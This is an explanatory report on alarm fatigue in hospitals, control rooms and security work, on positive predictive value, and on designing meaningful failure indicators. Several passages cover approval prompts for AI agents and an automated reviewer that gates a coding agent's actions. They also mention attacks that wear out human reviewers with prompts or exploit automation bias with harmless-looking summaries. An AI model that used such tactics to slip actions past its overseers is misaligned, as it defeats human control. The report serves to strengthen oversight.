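# Alarm fatigue and meaningful failure indicators in human supervision of automated systems

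## What are alarm fatigue and a meaningful failure indicator?

Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after many earlier ones needed no action. It affects nurses, control-room operators, security analysts and software engineers. People who supervise AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer) now face a similar problem. Alarm fatigue is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The related engineering problem is how to build a failure indicator that is still worth checking when the system breaks.

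Suppose an office dashboard has a light marked "Backup". Every night a program copies the company's files to a second machine, and every morning an automatic check looks for the copy. In March the company replaced the second machine, but nobody updated the check. It kept looking for the old machine, found nothing and turned the light red. An engineer investigated that week, saw that the copies were fine and left the check as it was. The light stayed red all spring and summer. On the 200th day the new machine's disk filled up and the backup failed. The light was already red, so it didn't change, and nobody looked at it. The office found out three weeks later, when someone asked to restore a deleted folder.

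That office is invented, but similar cases have happened. In a 2011 statement on a gas release at a DuPont plant, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) described an alarm that went off when a safety disc burst. After a history of false alarms, the operators had come to regard it as a nuisance they could safely ignore. About 2,000 pounds of methyl chloride, a toxic gas, had escaped by the time a separate air monitor alerted the staff.

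### The terms

In this report, "alarm" and "alert" mean the same thing. The other terms need separate definitions because several of them can apply to the same red light.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (alert) | A signal meant to make a person act | A smoke detector sounding in a hallway |
| Health check | An automatic test, repeated at intervals, of whether a system is working | A program that requests a shop's web page every minute and notes whether it loads |
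| Approval prompt | A request by an AI agent that a person allow or refuse one proposed action | A coding agent asking whether it may delete a folder |
| False alarm | An alarm that goes off when the condition it reports is absent | A car alarm that starts when a lorry drives past |
| Non-actionable alarm | An alarm, true or false, that calls for no action from the person who receives it | A low-toner warning that reaches a whole office, when one person orders the toner |
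| Standing alarm | An alarm that stays active for so long that it no longer tells anyone about a change | An engine light that has been on since last winter |
| Silent failure | A failure that produces no signal, so that the display looks the same as in normal operation | A smoke detector with a dead battery |

The backup light was a false alarm for 199 days and a standing alarm for most of them. The failure on day 200 was silent even though a red light was on, because the dashboard looked exactly as it had the day before.

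The process-industry standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 define "alarm" more strictly than the table does. They reserve the word for a condition "requiring a timely response", according to *When is an alarm not an alarm?*, a page by the consultancy exida. By that definition, much of what fills a typical alarm screen is not an alarm, and exida blames the habit of using the screen for everything an operator might need to know. The table's wider definition is more useful here because the signals that the strict one excludes are those that cause alarm fatigue.

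The meaning of "standing" also varies. In IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide for process plants, an alarm is standing for as long as its condition lasts, even if only two minutes, and becomes "stale" after an extended period such as 24 hours. The table's "standing alarm" is therefore what industry calls a stale alarm. The guide's target is fewer than five or ten stale alarms, depending on the standard, and it rates more than 20 as poor. Older figures from the Energy Institute (2011), which count standing alarms in the looser sense, give a rough idea of how far plants exceeded the recommended average of 9: oil and gas plants had 50, power plants 65 and petrochemical plants 100.

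"Actionable" is the hardest term to define. Under the medical standard IEC 60601-1-8, an alarm is actionable if someone should intervene, within a time that depends on its priority, to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) adapts this definition so that a computer can label past alarms from hospital records. Its rules count an alarm as actionable if staff actually intervened within the time window, and checking on the patient does not count as intervening. Both choices are defensible, but the first can mislabel alarms. If a nurse ignores an alarm that called for treatment, the record shows no intervention and the alarm is labelled non-actionable, so alarm fatigue could itself make alarms look less useful than they were.

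### Four outcomes and a threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint stimuli, applies to any person or device that must decide whether something is present. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper that applies the theory to attention, describes the simplest version, in which the evidence falls somewhere on a single scale and the detector responds if the evidence passes a threshold. When the condition is present, an alarm that sounds is a hit and one that stays quiet is a miss. When the condition is absent, an alarm that sounds is a false alarm and one that stays quiet is a correct silence (the paper's term is "correct rejection").

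A smoke detector makes errors because fires and harmless events can produce similar readings. Burnt toast can put more smoke under a kitchen ceiling than a small fire in the next room. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms from toast but causes the detector to miss some small fires, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, the owner needs a detector with better sensitivity, meaning one whose readings for "fire" and "no fire" overlap less.

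Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a worked case of the exchange. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software, and auto mode puts an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions, in the place of the person who would otherwise approve them. A fast first stage, with instructions to err toward blocking, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. With a slower second stage re-examining whatever the first had flagged, the wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% and the misses rose to 17%. The second stage can only release what the first has stopped, so the misses were never going to fall. (The figure for misses rests on 52 recorded cases, so 17% is about nine actions.)

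Those percentages describe the detector. A person who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is that something is wrong. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that report a real problem. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, an experiment in which people looked for faulty products with the help of an alarm system, the better of two systems had a positive predictive value of 0.9, meaning that nine in ten of its red cues were correct, and the weaker one had a value of 0.7. Half of all the products in that experiment were faulty, which raises the positive predictive value. The same detector has a far lower value where failures are rare, as the calculation in the next section shows.

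The backup light was always red, so it signaled every failed backup, a hit rate of 100%. But it was correct on only one day in 200, a positive predictive value of 0.5%.

A high positive predictive value is not enough either. The low-toner warning is always true but useless to nearly everyone who gets it. Klopfenstein and colleagues complain that many research projects have classified alarms only as true or false, without asking whether anyone needed to act on them.

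### What alarm fatigue is not

The word "fatigue" is slightly misleading. A tired person responds worse to everything and recovers with sleep, whereas alarm fatigue attaches to particular alarms. A well-rested engineer who walks past the red light will still react to the fire bell. Medical definitions blur this distinction. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, whose wording appears in *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality*, treats alarm fatigue as sensory overload that leads to desensitisation and missed alarms. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of 32 publications, add emotional strain to their working definition. The usual measurements are just as broad. Of the 27 measurement methods in the review, 16 were questionnaires and only six were observations or direct measurements of things like response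 time. A nurse who is sick of alarms but still answers every one can score high on a questionnaire about strain. The response is what matters for safety, so the definition at the top of this section covers only that.

Attention also declines over a long watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth began to study it systematically during the Second World War. A radar operator some way into a shift, for example, starts to miss faint, rare blips. The backup light, by contrast, was clear and easy to find. People had noticed it, drawn a reasonable conclusion and stopped acting on it.

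Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports or proposes without checking. Alarm fatigue has the opposite effect, leading people to give a machine's warnings too little credit. The same person can have both, trusting the green lights on a dashboard and ignoring the red one.

### How the term spread

Researchers call the loss of trust caused by false alarms the "crying wolf" effect, after the fable. Process engineers faced the problem on a large scale before hospitals named it alarm fatigue. On old control-room panel boards, each alarm needed space and wiring, so adding one often meant removing another. Digital control systems removed that limit in the mid-1980s. Engineers could now add an alarm by typing in a value, and plants soon had alarms on almost everything. By 1990, a group of Honeywell's industrial customers had formed a task force on the problem. In 1994, operators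 at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a five-hour barrage of alarms before the explosion there.

The term "alarm fatigue" had appeared in the title of a nursing article by 2010. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a formal warning about it, and the following year it made alarm safety a national goal. The research is recent. The publications that Michels and colleagues reviewed date from 2012 to 2024, and 72% of them appeared in the last six years of that period. Many do not formally define the term. Meanwhile, people had also begun applying it to weather warnings and to the child-abduction alerts that North American authorities send to mobile phones.

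Writers on AI agents have borrowed a related term, "approval fatigue", from security researchers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses it to describe people who approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

### Why an approval prompt is an alarm

Like an alarm, a permission prompt interrupts someone and asks for a judgement before something happens. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, which is a very low threshold for detecting dangerous actions. Most of the prompts are therefore likely to be for safe, routine commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, though an approval does not prove that the action was harmless. A person who has seen hundreds of prompts for ordinary commands has much the same experience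 as a nurse on a ward where alarms sound often.

A person can ignore a ringing bell and keep working, but an unanswered prompt holds up the agent, and the quickest way to clear it is to approve. This makes the prompt worse than a bell, because approvals given without attention look like consent in the record. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

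Alarm fatigue and automation bias are also harder to separate here, since a click on "approve" both dismisses a warning and accepts a machine's proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes them. It reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also reports that Google DeepMind expects some attacks to wear out human reviewers with prompts, and others to show them harmless-looking summaries and rely on automation bias.

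### A test for a meaningful indicator

An indicator is meaningful if it changes when the system's condition changes, if it distinguishes "working", "failed" and "unknown", and if a person who sees it knows what to do.

A meaningful failure indicator has to change, which rules out both standing alarms and lights that are always green. An always-green light is just as uninformative as a standing alarm, but people complain about it less.

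Designers tend to leave out the "unknown" state, which applies when a health check could not run and so provides no information about the system. Showing this state as green hides a possible failure, and showing it as red may start a run of false alarms. The person reading the display needs to see that the result is missing.

The principle that an alarm should call for a clear action is long established in process plants. Guidance from the British safety regulator, HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, says every alarm should be useful and relevant to the operator and have a defined response, with enough time to carry it out. Many approval prompts don't meet this standard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports it analysed. These prompts showed commands but not what the commands would do to the user's files,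 so the user had no basis for deciding whether to approve them. For example, a request to run a script named setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

The backup light fails on every count. It looked the same on day 199, when the copies were fine, as on day 200, when they were not. It was red because the check could not find the machine it was looking for, so it showed "failed" when the true status was "unknown". The label "Backup" did not indicate who should do what. Anyone who noticed the light would have had to investigate from scratch, as the engineer did in March, and would have had good reason to expect the same result.

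Four remedies apply to that office and to larger systems. The first is to remove alarms that call for no action, so that a red light is unusual enough to be worth a look. The second is to make success explicit. The system records each finished copy in a form anyone can check, and sends a regular signal of normal operation, called a heartbeat, whose absence raises an alarm. The third is to make the backup idempotent, which means that running it twice leaves the same result as running it once, so anyone in doubt can run it again. The fourth is re-verification, which means testing a system and its alarms again after something they depend on has changed. In this office, that meant testing the light in March, on the day the new machine arrived.

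## Why do people stop responding to alarms that are usually false?

People who ignore an alarm have often learned, correctly, that most of its past warnings were false. Even a very good detector can give mostly false alarms when faults are rare, because it has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm for every chance to raise a true one.

### How an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms

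Three numbers determine an alarm's positive predictive value (PPV). The base rate *p* is how often the fault is present when the detector checks. The hit rate *H* is how often the alarm sounds when the fault is present, and the false-alarm rate *F* is how often it sounds when the fault is absent.

PPV = (p × H) ÷ (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

The top of the fraction counts true alarms and the bottom counts all alarms.

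If a health check runs 100,000 times on a system that has a fault in 1 of every 1,000 runs, there will be 100 faulty runs and 99,900 healthy ones. If the check detects 99% of the faults and raises false alarms on 1% of the healthy runs, it will produce 99 real alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of the 1,098 alarms are real.

An engineer could raise the threshold so that the check catches 90% of faults and gives a false alarm on only 0.1% of healthy runs.

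| Per 100,000 runs | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 99 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 100 |
| All alarms | 1,098 | about 190 |
| PPV | 9% | 47% |

Nearly half of the alarms are now real, but the check misses ten faults instead of one.

Real detectors can be much worse than this. Airports use scanners that mark possible explosives in X-ray images of cabin bags. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, give hit rates of 75–90% and false-alarm rates of 6–20% for the current generation. Even if one bag in 1,000 held a bomb, far more than any airport sees, a scanner with the best of those rates would have a PPV of only 1.5%.

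### Four explanations

Habituation is the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, describe the usual theory of how it works. When a person first sees a warning, they form a mental model of it. The brain compares each later warning with that model and weakens the response if the two match. The person doesn't choose to respond less and may not notice that they do. The process doesn't depend on whether the warning is accurate, so the response to a true alarm should also fade if the alarm repeats often enough.

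Reasoned discounting is closer to a decision. The person has noticed that the alarm is usually false and gives it the weight it seems to deserve. Whether that is wise depends on how long a check takes and how much time a missed fault would waste, as well as on how often the alarm is right. Suppose checking an alarm takes ten minutes and missing a fault leads to 20 hours of repairs. Checking is worthwhile whenever the PPV is above 10 ÷ 1,200, or 0.8%, so the engineer in the example, whose alarm has a PPV of 9%, should check every time. If the repair took only an hour, the break-even point would be 17% and she should ignore every alarm. A perfectly rational person who could not tell one alarm from the next would therefore check either all of them or none.

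Limited capacity is a simpler reason. A person with too much to do can believe that an alarm may be real and still leave it because another task can't wait.

Even people who respond to an alarm may miss the fault, because people are poor at detecting rare targets. Someone who has opened a hundred logs and found nothing expects to find nothing in the next one, so they may stop looking sooner and interpret ambiguous evidence as harmless.

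All four can be at work in the same person, but they predict different results when something about the alarm or the job changes.

| Change | Habituation | Reasoned discounting | Limited capacity | Rare targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of alarms, but more are true | Little effect | More responses | Little effect | Fewer faults missed during checks |
| Same alarms with a new appearance | Response recovers | No lasting effect | Little effect | Little effect |
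| A few days without the alarm | Response partly recovers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Less other work | Little effect | Little effect, unless checking becomes cheaper | More responses | More time to search |

### Responses follow the odds

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people reacted to warnings with different PPVs. The participants also had a tracking task, and bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick reactions to warnings. They reacted quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low values, reaction times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one. Quick reactions were still more common at a PPV of 39%, but slow ones were more common at 25%, the lowest value tested.

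Getty and colleagues judged these strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties on offer. The cut-off, somewhere between 25% and 39%, therefore depends on those payoffs, and a control room would have a different one. Still, the loose health check in the example, at 9%, is well below that range, and the strict one, at 47%, is above it.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often and how quickly 138 students responded to alarms that interrupted a demanding task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly three-quarters of the alarms when three-quarters were true. Psychologists call this probability matching. About 10% answered all the alarms or none.

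Matching does worse than the all-or-none rule. If 75% of alarms are true and a student answers 75% of them at random, the student makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Answering every alarm would be right 75% of the time. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, a study of choices with money at stake, found that people kept matching even when the outcomes had no pattern to exploit, and that many of them rated the all-or-none strategy as better once someone described it to them. This kind of discounting is therefore only partly reasoned, since people learn the odds fairly well but then apply them by intuition.

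Because of matching, a stricter alarm threshold can lead to more repairs even though it detects fewer faults. Suppose an engineer answers 9% of the alarms from a loose health check and 47% of those from a strict one. The engineer then deals with about nine of the 99 faults that the loose check detects, and about 43 of the 90 that the strict check detects. The strict check therefore leads to nearly five times as many repairs. An engineer who answered every alarm instead of matching would catch more faults with the loose threshold, but would have to investigate almost six times as many alarms.

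People discount invalid warnings only partly. In an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to invalid ones until the end. They found these especially hard to ignore when the warning was part of the same display as the information they were judging.

The students in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues could only respond to an alarm or ignore it. Most operators can also check the underlying data first. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied the effect of this option in four experiments with a total of 256 participants and PPVs from 10% to 90%. In the experiment that offered no way to check, most participants left a significant number of alarms unanswered when the PPV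 was 50% or less. This effect shrank dramatically when participants could compare an alarm with the data behind it. It stayed small when checking took more effort, but giving participants an additional task did make a difference.

These experiments fit discounting much better than habituation. Manzey and colleagues raised the PPV by making faults more frequent, so the participants with the most trustworthy alarms should have heard the most alarms. If repetition alone dulled the response, those participants should have responded least. The effect of the additional task also gives some support to the limited-capacity explanation, although workload seems to act partly through discounting, because each check takes attention away from the additional task.

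### Compliance and reliance

An alarm also provides information when it is silent. Meyer proposed that people have two separate kinds of trust in a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, gives the example of a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies by acting against the ice when the light comes on, and relies on the light by continuing to fly as normal while it is off.

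If people were consistent, false alarms would reduce compliance and misses would reduce reliance. Silence has its own predictive value, which is the share of silent results that are correct. In the health-check example, this value is almost perfect at either setting. A fault is present in about one silent result in 99,000 with the loose threshold and about one in 10,000 with the strict one. The engineer therefore has good reason to relax when the alarm is silent, however annoying it is when it sounds.

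Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article, tested whether people are consistent. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which took some mental arithmetic to work out. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a fault. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the others had one that was right on only 60% of trials. Its errors were either all false alarms or all misses, and the researchers told the students in advance which kind to expect.

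| Alarm | Errors in 80 trials | Average time to report a fault | Time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | None | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded as fast as those with the perfect alarm, so misses did not harm compliance. False alarms slowed responses by a factor of four, and students with the false-alarm-prone system were both slower and less accurate than students with no alarm.

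When they lost trust in the alarm, they double-checked it rather than ignoring it. They reported a fault after 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones, which they could have done only by reading the gauge.

The false alarms also reduced reliance. This system never missed a fault, so the students could safely have given the joystick their full attention until the alarm sounded. But they tracked the ball worse than students with the perfect alarm, even before any alarm had gone off. They also seemed to track it worse than students with the miss-prone alarm, who had good reason to watch the gauge, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

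Dixon and colleagues suggest three reasons why false alarms might damage both kinds of trust:

- The extra noise itself may pull attention away from the other task.
- A false alarm is obvious at once, whereas a miss may go unnoticed for some time. People may therefore conclude that the whole system is unreliable, without separating its two kinds of error.
- People may look at the gauge early, so as to be ready to judge the next alarm.

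The researchers doubted that students were looking early, because looking early should have made decisions faster and the decisions were slower. The explanation is more plausible than they allowed, because the experiment gave students a good reason to look early. The false-alarm-prone system sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always within 12 seconds of the start, so a student who saw a quiet screen could expect an alarm almost immediately. That alarm rate is extreme, though some hospital wards and control rooms have similar rates. It also left only eight silent trials per student, and the silent trials are the cleanest test of reliance.

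*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tracked the eye movements of people flying a simulated drone with a perfect alarm, a 60% reliable alarm, or no alarm. Frequent false alarms led them to look more at the system gauges and less at their other tasks, although the study had low statistical power.

Results from other experiments conflict on whether false alarms are worse than misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that miss-prone alerts impaired performance, and that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. They concluded that designers can justify raising the false-alarm rate. The difference may come from how quickly people could dismiss a false alarm. In the experiment by Dixon and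 colleagues, every check required mental arithmetic, and the researchers had deliberately made the gauge hard to read.

In a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon put the break-even point at a reliability of about 70%, below which people did worse with an imperfect aid than with none. This figure is easy to misuse because "reliability" here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including those where it correctly gives no alarm. The loose health check in the example is 99% reliable by that measure, but 91% of its alarms are false. Reliability and PPV are similar in experiments where half the trials contain a fault, but PPV can be much lower than reliability when faults are rare, as they are in nearly every real system. A high reliability figure therefore doesn't ensure that people will respond to the alarm.

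### Warnings that people stop reading

The best evidence for habituation comes from computer security warnings, the boxes that appear before someone opens a dangerous website or installs an app. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at such warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after the second exposure and fell further with each repetition. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

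Vance and colleagues extended this to a working week. On each of five days, 15 people lay in a scanner and rated the severity of 40 different warnings, each shown four times. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed, for example by gaining a red background, a symbol or a jiggling movement. The researchers also mixed in ordinary software screens, some repeated and some new, to separate habituation from tiredness. Brain activity and eye movements both declined over the week. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 places on the screen on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

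A person may look less at a familiar warning because they recognise it at a glance, and still respond correctly. So Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which students installed apps on their own phones over three working weeks.

The students had to choose, install and rank three apps a day from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a box listed the permissions the app requested, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper. About a third of the boxes included a worrying permission, such as charging purchases to the student's credit card or deleting photos. The researchers instructed the students not to install those apps, and every student had to pass a quiz on which permissions were forbidden. Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part for long enough to be counted, and they saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

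At the start, students in both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same box rejected 55%, and those whose box kept changing its appearance rejected 76%.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this "crying wolf" explanation but answer that it applied equally to both groups, yet only one group's performance fell steeply. That is a good argument that discounting can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups. It doesn't cover the 11-point decline among students with the changing box, who may have habituated more slowly or may have discounted the danger. If the gap arose just because the changing boxes were more eye-catching, the two groups should have differed from the first day, but they started level.

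Habituation is stronger here than in the alarm experiments, probably because people have to read a permission box to get its message, whereas they get an alarm's message as soon as it sounds. Once people stop reading, they can't tell a dangerous request from a routine one. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people clicked through a rapid series of dialog boxes, and only 14% noticed immediately when the text changed. An AI agent's approval prompt is a similar box, and a later section covers an experiment on whether testers read such prompts.

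### Students and trained operators

Short experiments with students are a reasonable guide to how habituation develops. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) concluded from a five-day scanning study that single-session experiments are valid substitutes for longer ones. The three-week phone experiment showed a similar pattern of decline with far fewer warnings a day, though three weeks is still short compared with years on a hospital ward.

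Students are a poorer guide to how often operators will ignore an alarm, partly because faults are far too common in the laboratory. Dixon and colleagues put a fault in half the trials, and Bliss and colleagues used alarms that were true at least 25% of the time. Manzey and colleagues note that positive predictive values (the share of alarms that are true) below 50% are much more common in real settings. An operator may see one real fault in a year, which is too few to learn from experience how often an alarm is true.

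The stakes in the experiments also differ from those in a hospital, in ways that push response rates in opposite directions. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students could earn a bonus of up to €8. A nurse who ignores a true alarm may lose a patient, which is a strong reason to answer alarms that a student would skip. But a nurse also has other patients, and each unnecessary trip to a bedside takes time away from them.

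Trained operators also usually know how to check an alarm. They can look at a second instrument or ask a colleague, and they may know that a particular sensor is unreliable in wet weather. Being able to check alarms made a large difference in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, so experienced staff would probably ignore fewer alarms than participants in laboratory tasks that don't allow checking. Some findings from hospitals and other workplaces conflict with the laboratory results, as the next section describes.

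Recent experiments with professionals are scarce. The study by Huegli and colleagues comes closest to filling this gap, although it doesn't directly replicate the older work. They tested 112 certified airport screeners during working hours and analysed the results of 99. The screeners searched realistic X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives with the help of a simulated explosives detector whose alarms were correct about 60% of the time. The false alarms marked either a harmless bag or a harmless part of a bag that contained a gun or knife. Screeners missed more knives when the detector marked the wrong part of the bag.

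Huegli and colleagues had expected this, because a bright frame draws the eye away from the rest of the image. If they are right, the screeners gave wrong alarms too much attention, which is the opposite of alarm fatigue. But the experiment lasted about 90 minutes, so it can't show what months of wrong frames would do. Prohibited items were in 24% of the bags, so it also reveals little about how people search when targets are rare. None of the alarm experiments above properly tested the rare-target explanation, and it remains the least certain of the four for alarms.

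### Choosing a remedy

When an alarm's meaning is clear as soon as it sounds, the experiments suggest that people stop responding because they discount it as probably false, and that workload makes this worse. Rewording such an alarm, or making it louder or more urgent, won't help for long, because people are responding to how often it has been right. The designer has to make more of the alarms true or make each one easier to check. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that even a fairly laborious check is much better than none, provided that people aren't overloaded with other work.

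For messages that people must read, habituation is the better-supported explanation. Varying a message's appearance may help, and so may a break from it, given the overnight recovery that Vance and colleagues measured. Neither fully solves the problem. Students who saw the changing box were still installing about a quarter of the risky apps after three weeks.

Changing the appearance of a mostly false alarm could waste attention. If the backup light from the previous section had turned a new colour every morning, the engineer would probably have kept looking at it for longer, and would have found the copies in order 199 times. Varied colours would also confuse operators in a control room that uses colour to show how urgent an alarm is.

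If people still check but no longer expect to find anything, a designer can plant something for them to find. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of real passengers' bags, so screeners see targets much more often than they otherwise would. Similarly, a team that maintains backups could break a test copy from time to time and see whether anyone reports it.

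## What does alarm fatigue do in hospitals, control rooms and security teams?

Most hospital alarms need no action, and nurses leave many of them unanswered. There is much less evidence that staff miss the alarms that matter. Nurses and air traffic controllers can often tell that an alarm can wait because they usually know a good deal about the patient or aircraft concerned. The students in most laboratory experiments had no such knowledge. Knowing the situation helps little when alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them, as they did at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994.

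### How many alarms there are

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. The monitors, which track heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would have heard one about every four minutes.

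Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms. For each alarm, they had seven recordings of the heart's electrical signal, while the bedside screen showed only two. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms, because the monitor could not pick up that person's faint heartbeat in most of the recordings. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

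False alarm rates varied widely around this average, depending on the type of alarm. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, were false 32% of the time, compared with 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. A nurse who has learned this difference has good reason to respond faster to a ventricular fibrillation alarm.

Many of the true alarms did not require treatment either. Guidelines at the time advised treating ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, only if it lasted 30 seconds or more. After excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for this rhythm. Only 12 of these were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more, all of which were life-threatening.

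The largest group of alarms in the study, about 855,000 messages, reported extra heartbeats that doctors used to treat with drugs. Doctors stopped this treatment after a 1989 trial linked the drugs to more deaths than a placebo, but the monitors kept reporting the beats. Another patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate just above the default limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

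Newer counts are just as large. Klopfenstein and colleagues built a database of almost 13.5 million alarms from the intensive care units of one German hospital between August 2019 and June 2021, although the logs were complete for only one unit. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less.

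Such counts are hard to compare. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care. The San Francisco data give 187, or about 1,250 if silent messages are included. An older American database gave only 48. Drew and colleagues attribute this to the patients, who all had a pressure sensor in an artery and were under sedation, so they moved less and set off fewer alarms.

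### Where "80 to 99%" comes from

Articles on alarm fatigue often report that roughly 80 to 99% of alarms are false or unimportant, but they differ on which alarms they count. *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms* (Glover, Vitoux and colleagues, 2018) uses the range for alarms that are clinically insignificant or require no intervention. A systematic review, *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, gives 85–99% for alarms that are "false or clinically insignificant". *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives 86–99.5% for false alarms alone.

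The 85–99% version goes back at least to the Joint Commission's 2013 warning, which gave it as an estimate of the share of alarm signals that needed no clinical intervention. Later writers recast some of these non-actionable alarms as false alarms.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, avoided calling alarms "true" or "false" because researchers use those words in different ways. They filmed care at a children's hospital and classified alarms by whether they needed action. On an ordinary ward, 99% did not. In the same group's larger 2017 study, almost all of the 11,745 alarms were valid but only 50 were critical, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). Depending on the definition, a writer could honestly summarise those data as "almost no false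 alarms" or "more than 99% useless alarms".

*Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites one count that found 15.3% of alarms to be false and another source that reported that 85–99% of alarms needed no intervention.

| Alarms counted | False | Non-actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Six heart-rhythm alarms in adult intensive care (Drew and colleagues) | 89% | No overall figure |
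| True ventricular tachycardia alarms in the same units | 0% | 93% |
| Intensive care alarms in a study that Lu and colleagues cite | 15% | No figure |
| Alarms on a children's ward, 2015 (Bonafide and colleagues) | Category not used | 99% |
| Alarms on a children's ward, 2017 (HealthDay) | Almost none | More than 99% |
| Intensive care alarms in earlier research (Klopfenstein and colleagues) | No figure | More than 77% |

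It is therefore reasonable to say that around 80 to 99% of alarms from patient monitors need no action, but wrong to say that this many are false, except for particular types of alarm. The figure also doesn't apply to all medical devices. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, mostly raise alarms that someone has to deal with, such as an empty bag or a blocked tube. Glover and colleagues, who work for a pump manufacturer, cite studies in which pumps produced 10–12% of intensive care alarms and none of those were ineffective.

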